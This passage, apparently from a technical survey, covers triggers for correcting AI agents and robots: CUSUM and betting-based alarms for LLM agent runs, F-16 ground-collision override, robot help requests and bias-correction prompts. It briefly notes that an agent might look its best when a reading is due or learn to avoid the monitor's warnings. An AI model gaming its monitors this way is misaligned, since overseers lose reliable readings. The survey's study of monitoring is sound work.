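Real judges make mistakes. If the judge recognizes drift with probability $p$ at each check, the mean delay rises to $N(1/p - 1/2)$. With $p = 0.8$, checks must run about every 18 steps to keep the delay at 14. If the judge also wrongly flags a healthy run in 5% of checks, that schedule produces a false alarm roughly every 360 steps, nearly three times as often as the CUSUM rule. An overseer can reduce false alarms by accumulating the judge's verdicts over several checks, but this lengthens the delay.

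### Skipping readings while the evidence is low

When readings are expensive, there is an intermediate option. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the field, gives the price of measurements and the battery life of remote sensors as reasons to take fewer readings. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, modify CUSUM so that it skips readings when drift looks unlikely. They let the sum $W$ fall below zero. While it is below zero the monitor takes no readings, and $W$ rises by a fixed amount $\mu$ at each step until it is back at zero:

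$$W_{t+1} = \begin{cases} W_t + \log\dfrac{f_1(b_{t+1})}{f_0(b_{t+1})} & \text{if } W_t \ge 0 \text{ (take a reading)},\\[2ex] \min(W_t + \mu,\; 0) & \text{if } W_t < 0 \text{ (skip)}. \end{cases}$$

The alarm threshold works as before. The more reassuring a score is, the further it pushes $W$ below zero and the longer the pause that follows.

On the ten scores above, with $\mu = 0.1$, skipping saves readings but delays the alarm. The score of 0.3 at step 1 takes $W$ to −0.2, so the monitor skips steps 2 and 3. The score of 0.1 at step 4 takes $W$ to −0.4, so the monitor skips steps 5 to 8, the first four steps of the drift. It then reads steps 9 and 10, which bring $W$ to 2.1, compared with 4.2 without skipping. If later scores average 1.2, as the drift scores have so far, the alarm comes at step 13, after seven readings instead of ten and with a delay of eight steps instead of five.

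On course, each reading lowers the sum by a certain amount on average, and each skipped step raises it by $\mu$. The share of steps that the monitor reads is therefore roughly

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + D_0},$$

where $D_0$ is that average fall (the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the other direction, of $f_0$ from $f_1$). In simulations with a shift of 0.75 standard deviations and $\mu = 0.1$, this formula predicts 26%, and Banerjee and Veeravalli measured just under 25% at a high alarm threshold.

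In the same setting, reading half the steps made the delay only slightly longer than under ordinary CUSUM, and reading a quarter of them added about six steps. Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that the extra delay stays below a fixed limit however rare the designer makes false alarms. Once evidence of drift starts to build up, $W$ is above zero and the monitor reads every step, so most of the extra delay comes at the start. Skipping half the readings at random nearly doubles the delay, because the monitor keeps missing half the evidence after the drift begins. The survey describes a related rule for cases where the designer knows roughly how often changes happen. At moderate false-alarm rates, it cuts readings by more than half while keeping the delay within 10% of the best possible.

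Measuring rarely, as well as correcting rarely, makes sense when the readings themselves are expensive, as when a judge has to produce every score. In the invented prices used earlier, a judge call costs 1 unit and a step off course costs 2. If an agent works for 40 steps before it drifts, reading only a quarter of them saves 30 units, while six more steps of drift cost 12, so the skipping rule is clearly better. If a step off course costs 20, the same six steps cost 120, and the rule costs more than it saves.

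Unlike ordinary CUSUM, it can also stop measuring for an arbitrarily long time after one exceptionally reassuring reading, so its worst-case delay under Lorden's criterion is infinite. Banerjee and Veeravalli limit how far the sum can fall, which limits how long any pause can last. The pauses would need to be short for an agent that might learn to look its best when a reading is due.

### Betting that a run will fail

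An average run length of 1,000 steps means one false alarm per 1,000 on-course steps, on average. An operator who stops agents on an alarm may care more about the share of good runs lost, which depends on how many steps each run takes. At this rate, a false alarm occurs in roughly 3% of on-course runs of 32 steps, 10% of runs of 100 steps and 39% of runs of 500 steps.

Alarm rules based on betting limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole run instead. Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at every step that the run needs correcting. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to gain in a good run, whatever the strategy and whenever the betting ends. The gambler's wealth can therefore reach 100 in at most 1% of good runs. If it did so more often, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 would leave with more than one unit on average, which the odds rule out.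 So an alarm that fires when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever firing in a good run, no matter how long the run lasts or how often anyone checks. This is Ville's inequality. The CUSUM threshold comes from the same argument, applied to many short attempts rather than one long one.

Chen and colleagues use this idea in LeBet, short for "Learn then Bet". At each step, a set of rules gives a reading $X_t$ of 1 (a warning) or 0. LeBet multiplies the readings into a single quantity of evidence,

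$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\lambda}},$$

and intervenes when $E_t \ge 1/\alpha$. The reference level $p_0$ is the highest share of warnings that LeBet treats as normal, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bets. If warnings come up with probability $p_0$, each factor averages exactly 1 and the bets are fair.

LeBet learns its rules from complete past runs labelled as needing correction or not. Each rule is built from yes-or-no conditions on what has happened so far, such as a minimum number of tool errors in the last 50 steps. A language model proposed types of condition, and varying the numbers in them produced 5,356 conditions, half of them negations of the other half. A rule holds when all its conditions are true, and the monitor gives a warning when any rule holds. A search adds and removes conditions to find the set with the widest gap between good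 and bad runs. To allow for exceptions, it ignores the 10% of good runs with the most warnings and the 60% of bad runs with the fewest.

Chen and colleagues tested LeBet on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, with a coding agent that runs on the small model Ministral 3 8B. They learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on the other 120. The chosen monitor has seven rules. In the training runs, from step 50 on, the share of steps so far with a warning, after the exceptions, never rose above 68% in a good run or fell below 88% in a bad one. The reference level is the midpoint, 78%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the evidence has to reach 100 to raise an alarm. A warning raises the evidence by 6.5% and a step without one lowers it by 23%, so one step without a warning cancels about four warnings. Even if every step produces a warning, the evidence first passes 100 at step 73.

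On the test runs the monitor gave these results:

| | Without LeBet | With LeBet |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that finished | 120 | 88 |
| Successes among them | 22 | 19 |
| Precision (successes among finished runs) | 18.33% | 21.59% |
| Share of tokens saved | – | 34.46% |

LeBet stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, a false-positive rate of 13.64%. Its only correction here is to stop a run, which can't turn a failure into a success, so precision rose because LeBet stopped a larger share of the failures than of the successes. By this count, the agent used about 24% fewer tokens per solved issue but solved three fewer issues. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a solved issue is worth only what it costs to attempt, but not if a missed repair is expensive.

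The false-positive rate of 13.64% is compatible with the 1% limit set by $\alpha$, which covers only false alarms caused by chance in the betting. The search also allowed 10% of good runs to exceed the normal level of warnings, so the overall limit is 11% plus a margin for rules that fit the training runs by chance. With only 22 successes, the data fit any true rate between about 3% and 35%. In the training runs, LeBet stopped only one of 34 successes.

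In one test run, the agent kept trying the same edit, although the text it wanted to replace wasn't in the file. In another, the agent had changed the faulty permission setting by step 19 and went on testing. Both runs produced a warning at every step and reached the same evidence of 102.57 at step 73. LeBet stopped both, although the second would have succeeded. One of the rules behind these warnings requires at least two tool errors in the first 20 steps. Once an agent has made those errors, that part of the rule stays true for the rest of the run, even if the agent has recovered. Another rule holds when the agent has repeated *few* actions, which doesn't in itself suggest trouble, so a reader can understand what a rule says without always being able to tell why it works.

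LeBet doesn't restart its evidence product when it falls low, so it is slow to notice drift that begins late. Suppose half of the first 40 steps give warnings, a low share for this monitor, and the evidence falls to about 0.02. If the agent then drifts and every later step gives a warning, the alarm takes another 136 steps. LeBet tests whether the run as a whole looks like a failing one, which suits an operator who wants to save tokens on hopeless runs but is much less suited to catching the moment when a healthy run goes wrong. *E-detectors*, which *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) adopts for monitoring generative AI, apply the CUSUM restart to betting evidence. They respond faster to late changes but, like CUSUM, guarantee a rate of false alarms instead of a limit for the whole run.

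### Turning a judge's scores into a reliable alarm

Many developers already have a score for each step, from an LLM judge or from a model trained to rate reasoning. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping a run when its estimated probability of success falls below a fixed threshold, say 10%, doesn't control false alarms, even if the probabilities are well calibrated. Calibration means that one in ten runs scored at 10% succeeds, but it doesn't limit how many successful runs fall below 10% at some point. Each additional step gives a successful run another chance to fall below the threshold.

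E-valuator uses the whole sequence of scores so far. Its evidence is the ratio

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(S_1, \ldots, S_t)},$$

where $S_1, \ldots, S_t$ are the scores and the two densities describe sequences from failing and successful runs. If both densities were known exactly, a threshold of $1/\alpha$ would be enough, and no other valid bet would build up evidence faster on average against a failing run. In practice, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a simple classifier at each step. Because the estimate has errors, they set the threshold from separate calibration runs. They record the highest value that $M_t$ reaches in each successful run, then choose a threshold that few successful runs exceed, with a safety margin for the size of the sample.

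Because of the margin, guaranteeing a small false-alarm rate takes many successful calibration runs. The method needs at least $\log\delta/\log(1-\alpha)$ of them, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the calibration goes wrong. With Sadhuka and colleagues' split of the error between $\alpha$ and $\delta$, a total limit of 10% takes 49 successful runs and a limit of 1% takes 765. With fewer runs, the method sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. Chen and colleagues had 34 successful runs to learn from, too few for this method to guarantee even the 10% limit.

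Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematical and question-answering tasks. On the question-answering set HotpotQA, with a deliberately loose limit of 40% on false alarms, the results were:

| Method | False alarms among successful runs | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the judge's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a betting threshold of about $1/\alpha$ | 41% | 84% |
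| Raw score with a threshold from calibration runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Calibration brings false alarms under the limit, and the ratio then makes the alarm useful. The betting threshold lets false alarms slightly exceed the limit because the estimated ratio isn't an exactly fair bet.

E-valuator also stopped failing runs earlier than the other methods, but the savings were modest. On the MATH problem set, it used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, so accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach a similar accuracy. When the correction is to stop the run, every false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded, so the limit on false alarms also limits the disruption rate. Advice or a rollback may do less harm or more, and an alarm's accuracy alone doesn't show whether acting on it helps. In the experiments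 with tool-using agents, every score also required a call to Claude Haiku 3.5, which acted as the judge.

### When past runs are a poor guide

The CUSUM calculations assume that readings are independent, which is unrealistic for an agent. For example, an agent stuck on a failing test gets several bad scores in a row for one reason. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the average number of readings before a false alarm can fall by a factor of ten or more. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests looking for a change in how each reading depends on the earlier ones, instead of a change in the readings alone.

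LeBet and E-valuator calibrate on complete runs, so they allow for dependence within a run, but they need an assumption about how runs relate to each other. For E-valuator, the successful calibration runs must be independent draws from the same distribution as future successes. LeBet requires *exchangeability* within each class, which means that every ordering of the successful runs, including the next one, must be equally probable, and the same must hold for the failing runs. Exchangeable runs can be related, for instance because they all involve the same project, but the next run can't differ systematically from the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues also assume that leaving one run out of the training data rarely changes the monitor's behaviour much, which lets them learn and calibrate on the same runs.

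Many ordinary events break exchangeability. The operator may upgrade the model, add a tool or accept a new kind of task. An agent with a memory changes as it works. If the correction is advice instead of a stop, the later steps come from a corrected agent, and the calibration runs contain no such steps. Exchangeability also fails if the agent learns in training to avoid the monitor's warnings.

An alarm rule developed on one model can miss most drift on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) develops alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applies them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM rule detected the drift in 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simple threshold on a different score caught 11 and 16 of them, but also fired in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. In long conversations, performance began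 to decline at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a monitor's baseline.

Checking whether a trigger still works is harder for agents than for a production line, where an inspector can take the machine apart and find out when it slipped. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which applies CUSUM alarms to signals from agents, cites earlier work in which automatic methods with access to the complete record identified the step that caused a failure only 14.2% of the time. Without reliably knowing when the drift began, nobody can measure the detection delay accurately. False alarms are also hard to count once the system acts on them, because nobody can observe whether a stopped run would have succeeded. To keep the calibration up to date, the operator has to let some flagged runs continue.

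## Automatic override in aircraft and requests for help by robots

An alarm that adds up noisy evidence takes time to go off, and a fighter aircraft in a steep dive may be seconds from the ground. Engineers can calculate how long a correction can safely wait, because the physics of flight determines whether a pull-up will still clear the terrain. They can rarely do this for a robot that folds cloth or threads a ring over a peg. The robot can stop and ask a person for help, but researchers have had to train it to recognize when it needs help.

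### An override that waits until the last moment

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three increasingly urgent orders to recover. As the third came, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student woke up and began to pull up too, but the automatic recovery was already under way. The recorded warning and the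 instructor's orders both came in time, but neither could correct the dive without a conscious pilot.

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It compares this path with a terrain profile from an onboard elevation database, plus a safety buffer. When the predicted path touches the profile, an autopilot takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear. This is a form of event-triggered control, with the trigger based on the escape path rather than the aircraft's current course. A pilot can dive straight at the ground without triggering the system, as long as a pull-up would still clear the terrain and the buffer.

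The designers gave the system three main requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. To avoid harm, it stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed, during aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too steep an angle to the airflow. To avoid interference, it stays inactive during landings. The designers accepted that it would not prevent a dive into the ground under any of these conditions. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying.

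The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an effort to build open-source versions, gives the reasons for this order. An autopilot with a faulty reading of the aircraft's orientation might pull the aircraft into the ground. Pilots who are constantly interrupted will switch the system off, which removes all its protection. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who expected a single false recovery to be enough to get the system switched off. A needless correction can therefore do far more harm than the interruption itself, because it may also prevent every later correction the system would have made.

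To judge whether a recovery was needless, the designers used the *time available*, the number of seconds the recovery could still wait. If it started with zero seconds available, the aircraft would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers used the pilots' choices and ratings to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time available than this is not considered a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

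That leaves a window of 1.5 seconds in which the system can act without annoying the pilot or being too late. At the average rate of descent in the 2016 dive, an aircraft falls more than 1,300 feet in that time. The window exists only because alert pilots pull up well before they have to. If they routinely waited until the last instant, no trigger based on the flight path could distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who was about to pull up.

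The service record is good, though it comes from the organizations that developed and use the system. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Even if operational flights were just like the tests, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560 recoveries. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by pilots flying working aircraft into the ground. A count of saves can't confirm that estimate, because it leaves out any crashes in which the system was off, blocked or too late. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version in spring 2026, according to its *Airmen work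 on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

Auto GCAS also does not prevent collisions with other aircraft. Wetsig reports in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* that mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, and collisions with the ground for roughly half. The laboratory has built and flight-tested a system that combines protection against both, but when Wetsig wrote, it lacked a suitable data link for exchanging positions between aircraft. Aircraft must report their positions continually because, unlike terrain, they can't be mapped in a database beforehand.

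### Calculating the latest safe moment

Auto GCAS is an example of *run-time assurance*. A common form, the *Simplex architecture*, has a primary controller that runs the system in normal operation, a backup controller that can make the system safe, a monitor, and a switch between the two controllers. The primary controller may be a pilot, a neural network or any other system that nobody can fully verify. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can replace it with a more complex one without repeating the verification.

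Let $x$ be the current state, $u$ the action that the primary controller proposes, and $F(x,u)$ the state that would follow. A monitor of the kind that Hobbs and colleagues set out simulates the backup controller from $F(x,u)$ for $N$ steps. It allows $u$ only if

$$\phi_i(F(x,u)) \in C_A \;\text{ for } i = 0, \ldots, N-1, \qquad \phi_N(F(x,u)) \in C_b.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the state after $i$ steps under the backup controller, and $C_A$ is the set of allowed states. $C_b$ is a smaller set of states in which the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as those where a car is at rest or an aircraft is circling at a safe height. If the simulation fails, the backup controller takes over from $x$, where the previous check established that an escape exists. If the model is correct and the system starts in a state with an escape, the system never enters a state without one.

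A car heading for a wall shows how this produces a time limit. It travels at $v = 20$ metres per second, the wall is $d = 100$ metres away, and the brakes can slow it by $a = 5$ metres per second every second. Stopping takes $v^2/2a = 40$ metres. At constant speed, the time available is

$$t = \frac{d - v^2/2a}{v} = \frac{100 - 40}{20} = 3 \text{ seconds}.$$

The monitor can leave the driver in control for three seconds and must then brake. A simpler trigger, which brakes whenever the wall is within 40 metres, would brake at the right time only at this speed. At 10 metres per second, it would brake 30 metres too early. At 30 metres per second, it would brake 50 metres too late, and the car would hit the wall at about 22 metres per second.

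Checking less often makes the override more intrusive, so a designer who wants to correct as late as possible has to measure often. A monitor that checks ten times a second can brake within 2 metres of the latest safe point. One that checks once a second must brake whenever another second of driving would leave too little room, so it may brake up to 20 metres early.

The calculation also needs an accurate model. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second. If the monitor still brakes 40 metres from the wall, the car needs 67 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 12.6 metres per second. Designing for the wet road prevents the crash, but the monitor then takes over 27 metres too early whenever the road is dry. A designer who is unsure how well the backup will perform must accept either more needless corrections or some late ones. If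 the brakes don't work at all, the monitor can't prevent the crash by braking earlier.

Having more than one possible escape manoeuvre gives the primary controller more freedom. The F-16 needs only one because fighters climb so well. For slower aircraft that climb poorly but turn quickly, the FAA VAIL Project describes at least three: a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side. In one popular design, the monitor waits until only one workable manoeuvre remains and then carries it out. The extra options let the monitor take over later but require more simulation.

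Applying the method to an agent's decisions requires a broader idea of safety than avoiding collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a high-level driving command would leave the rest of the mission feasible, meaning that the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A command that passes every collision check can still fail this one, for example by using fuel the vehicle needs later.

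A monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it does so as soon as the danger condition no longer holds, the primary controller may steer back into danger, and control can switch rapidly between the two. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Separate conditions for starting and ending a correction matter even more when the backup is a person, who needs time to take over.

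### Separate thresholds for asking and letting go

Robots can learn a task by imitating demonstrations, but small errors soon take them into situations the demonstrator never met. An established method, DAgger, addresses this by having an expert give the correct action for every situation the robot reaches. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, a version that needs the expert less often. A second neural network predicts from each camera image whether the robot's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. The expert takes over when the network predicts such a difference.

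In a racing simulator, a driving network that had learned only from demonstrations often failed alone but drove perfectly when this trigger could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. Its share fell as the network trained further on the situations that had set off the trigger. But the expert was a rule-based program that could read the exact positions of all the cars and take over without delay. For a person, taking over ten times for one second each is much more work than taking over once for ten seconds.

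Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, put this difference into a formula for the human burden,

$$B = L\,C + D,$$

where $C$ is the number of switches between robot and human, $L$ is the time each switch takes, and $D$ is the number of actions the human performs. Time is measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each give a burden of $20L + 20$, while two takeovers of ten actions each give $4L + 20$. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40.

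SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to start and end a takeover, so it switches control often when the difference between the robot's proposed action and the human expert's fluctuates around that threshold. Suppose the difference at eight successive steps is 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and each switch takes as long as $L$ actions. With a single threshold of 0.5, the human takes over three times for one action each, and the burden is $6L + 3$. If a takeover starts above 0.5 but ends only below 0.25, the human takes over once for five actions, and the burden is $2L + 5$. The second burden is smaller whenever a switch takes more than half as long as an action.

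LazyDAgger uses this gap between thresholds, which control engineers call hysteresis. It also uses a better measurement to decide when to end a takeover than when to start one. Before a takeover, the robot can only predict how the human expert would act, but once the expert is in control, the system can compare the expert's actual action with the action the robot would have taken.

Hoque and colleagues tested both methods on a physical robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. Each method had ten attempts, with a human ready to help:

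| | Successes | Switches | Human actions | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 of 10 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

LazyDAgger had a lower burden than SafeDAgger if a switch of control took more than 0.28 times as long as an action, which is almost certain when a person has to stop other work. Both methods used the same rule to start a takeover, so the improvement came from ending it later. SafeDAgger often returned control before the robot was past the difficult part, and five of its attempts reached the limit on actions. Ending takeovers later did little to prevent missed requests. In three of SafeDAgger's attempts and two of LazyDAgger's, the robot failed because it didn't ask for help when its planned action was far from the right one.

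### Setting a trigger from a budget of attention

Predicted disagreement with an expert is a poor guide to danger. A robot arm can safely take many paths through empty space, but a tiny error may ruin its grip on an object. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) therefore uses two other measures, and the robot asks for help when either is too high.

*Novelty* measures how unfamiliar a situation is by how much the proposed actions of the robot's several control networks vary, each network having been trained on a different sample of the demonstrations. *Risk* is one minus a learned estimate of the chance of completing the task, with later successes given less weight. It is meant to detect situations that are familiar but difficult, such as a ring wedged against the side of a peg. The human hands control back only when the robot's proposed action is close to the human's and the risk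 has fallen below its median over past states.

The supervisor chooses the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help, say 1%, and this share determines the thresholds for asking. The novelty threshold is the value that only 1% of past states exceeded, and the risk threshold is set in the same way. The supervisor doesn't have to tune two unfamiliar scales by trial and error, and can change the share when needed, for example by lowering it at night, when fewer people are available.

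In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, novelty triggered a request for help at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Each rate is close to the 1% budget, but their total is nearly twice that because the full budget applied to each trigger separately. The budget also doesn't limit how long the human stays in control. During training, ThriftyDAgger asked for help 0.88 times per successful run and SafeDAgger 3.89 times, but the human performed 43.6 actions per run with ThriftyDAgger and only 19.8 with SafeDAgger. On these figures, ThriftyDAgger was less work for the human only if taking over and handing back control took longer, each time, than about eight actions.

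After training, the methods performed as follows, with takeovers and human actions averaged over the successful runs with help:

| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Takeovers per run | Human actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 4.00 | 19.5 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 1.73 | 12.6 |
| Human watches throughout | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.15 | 17.1 |
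| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 | 21.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 | 9.8 |

Each method also trained its own robot, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger. Even so, LazyDAgger's success rate was only slightly higher with help than without it, although the same kind of trigger had worked well on the cloth. Without the novelty reading, the robot rarely asked for help and often failed. ThriftyDAgger matched the success rate achieved when a person watched every step. It did so again on a physical surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs, where both methods succeeded in 15 of 15 attempts, with an average of 0.4 takeovers per run.

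In a study by Hoque and colleagues, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots at once. With the triggered methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot requested help. When they watched continuously, they had no game and decided for themselves when to take over.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human watches throughout | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
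| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with continuous watching, even though the participants were also playing a game. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people struggled to monitor three robots at once. SafeDAgger did worse than continuous watching, so using a trigger is not enough by itself. Its frequent requests interrupted the game and still left robots idle for longer than ThriftyDAgger's did. The study is small, but it directly compares human oversight at every step with triggered requests, and the result depended on how well-timed the requests were.

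### A margin from physics and a margin from data

When the time available to an F-16 reaches zero, it is too late to recover, whatever happened on earlier flights. ThriftyDAgger's risk score has no such fixed point. Hoque and colleagues require it only to separate risky states from others, and the budget, which protects the supervisor's time, then determines how many of the riskiest states lead to a request. If every state is safe, the robot still asks for help in the 1% with the highest risk scores. If a tenth of its states are dangerous and the thresholds come from those same states, a 1% risk trigger can fire in at most a tenth of the dangerous ones, so the budget can't guarantee the robot's safety.

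The two designs also respond to uncertainty in opposite ways. When Auto GCAS can't rely on its sensors, it does nothing, because a violent manoeuvre based on a false reading could kill the pilot. When ThriftyDAgger meets an unfamiliar situation, where its risk estimate is unreliable, it asks for help regardless of that estimate. Asking is reasonable because a needless request takes only some of a person's time, but the robot must be able to wait safely. *LazyDAgger* explicitly assumes that the task can be paused during a handover, and an aircraft in a dive can't pause.

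An LLM agent is mostly like the robot, since it can usually pause between steps and its monitor has to estimate drift from data. The monitor can also apply a check like the aircraft's to individual commands, by testing before each one runs whether a working backup could restore the current state afterwards. Deleting a file can be undone if a tested copy exists, but otherwise the last safe moment to intervene is before the command runs.

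## Correcting biased reasoning only after evidence accumulates

How well a robot timed its requests for help depended on its estimates of novelty and risk. The timing of corrections depends on similar estimates when a language model reasons step by step about people and may fall back on a stereotype. Kim and colleagues pair a CUSUM trigger, which adds up scores until they pass a threshold, with two ways of scoring each reasoning step, and compare both with reminders on a fixed schedule. Their models only answer multiple-choice questions, so the most harm a needless correction can do is make a correct answer wrong, which is easy to count.

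There is some reason to correct a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) examines models' reasoning on the same kind of question and describes how stereotypes in the intermediate steps can lead to biased answers. It also warns that superficial self-reflection can reinforce those stereotypes, which is relevant to Kim and colleagues' experiment because every correction in it is a prompt to reflect.

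### Questions with and without the evidence

The questions come from the Bias Benchmark for QA (*BBQ*; Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which has more than 58,000 questions built from hand-written templates, each about a documented stereotype. In one, a girl and a boy stay behind after their first maths class to speak to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The possible answers are the girl, the boy and "unknown". This version is *ambiguous* because it gives no evidence about who is bad at maths, so "unknown" is correct.

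The *disambiguated* version adds that the boy found the class too easy and asked to move up, while the girl was afraid of failing. The correct answer is now the girl, which matches the stereotype. Other versions swap the two children, so that the evidence points to the boy. Across the benchmark, the correct answer matches the stereotype in half of the disambiguated items.

A model that always answered "unknown" would get every ambiguous item right and every disambiguated one wrong. A correction that only makes a model more hesitant will therefore seem to remove bias on ambiguous items, and the harm will show only as lower accuracy on disambiguated ones.

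### Two ways to score a step

Kim and colleagues run each item under four conditions:

- **No correction.**
- **Fixed interval.** After every *N* steps, a general prompt asks the model to reconsider unsupported assumptions.
- **Triggered by answer probabilities.** A more targeted prompt, which names the suspected fault, goes in when the accumulated score passes a threshold.
- **Triggered by a judge.** The prompt is the same targeted one, but the scores come from an LLM judge.

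For the probability signal, the system works out after each step how likely each answer would be if the model had to answer at once. The score is

$$b_t = \max(0,\; p_t(s) - p_t(u)),$$

where $s$ is the answer that fits the stereotype and $u$ is "unknown". If the model gives "the girl" a probability of 0.7 and "unknown" 0.2, the score is 0.5. The judge instead reads the context, the question and the latest step, and returns a number from 0 (the step relies only on stated evidence) to 10 (it relies only on a stereotype). Dividing by 10 gives $b_t$.

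Both scores feed the same CUSUM rule. After each correction, the rule enters a one-step cooldown, during which the sum keeps updating but can't trigger another correction.

A run with the small model Mistral-7B shows how the scores accumulate. The judge gave each of the first two steps the maximum score of 1, and the allowance of 0.4 was subtracted from each score before it was added to the sum. The sum was 0.6 after the first step, which did not exceed the threshold of 0.6, and 1.2 after the second, which triggered the correction. The model then gave the correct answer. It gave the stereotyped answer without correction, and also under the fixed schedule, because the run ended before the first scheduled prompt.

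To choose the allowance $k$ and threshold $h$, Kim and colleagues do not aim for a given rate of false alarms. That would require a set of steps known to be healthy, and BBQ doesn't supply one, since a strong preference for the stereotyped answer may be justified by the evidence. They pick the pair with the highest value of

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{disambiguated}} - \text{bias rate}_{\text{ambiguous}} - \lambda \cdot \text{non-completion},$$

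with $\lambda = 1$, so that a run without an answer counts as much as a wrong one. Every candidate pair needs new runs. Replaying old scores would show when a different threshold fires but not what the model would have done next, because a correction changes all the later steps. The winning pair then has to beat the default on separate items.

### Fewer corrections and less damage on gpt-4o-mini

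OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini is available only through a text interface, so Kim and colleagues could use only the judge with it. They tested it on 252 items of each kind:

| Condition | Correct, disambiguated | Correct, ambiguous | Corrections per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 92.1% | 94.0% | 0 |
| Fixed interval | 82.9% | 95.2% | 1.00 |
| Triggered, model judges itself | 90.1% | 95.2% | 0.33 |
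| Triggered, independent judge | 89.7% | 93.7% | 0.16 |

On disambiguated items, scheduled prompts lowered the model's accuracy by 9.2 points, while triggered prompts lowered it by 2.0. Triggering made 0.60 corrections per item, against 1.00 for the schedule. If every correction did equal damage, 0.60 per item would have lowered accuracy by about 5.5 points, so the smaller number of corrections explains only part of the difference. A model may favour its own output when it judges itself, but using an independent judge instead barely changed the result on these items, with accuracy still 6.8 points higher under triggering than under the schedule.

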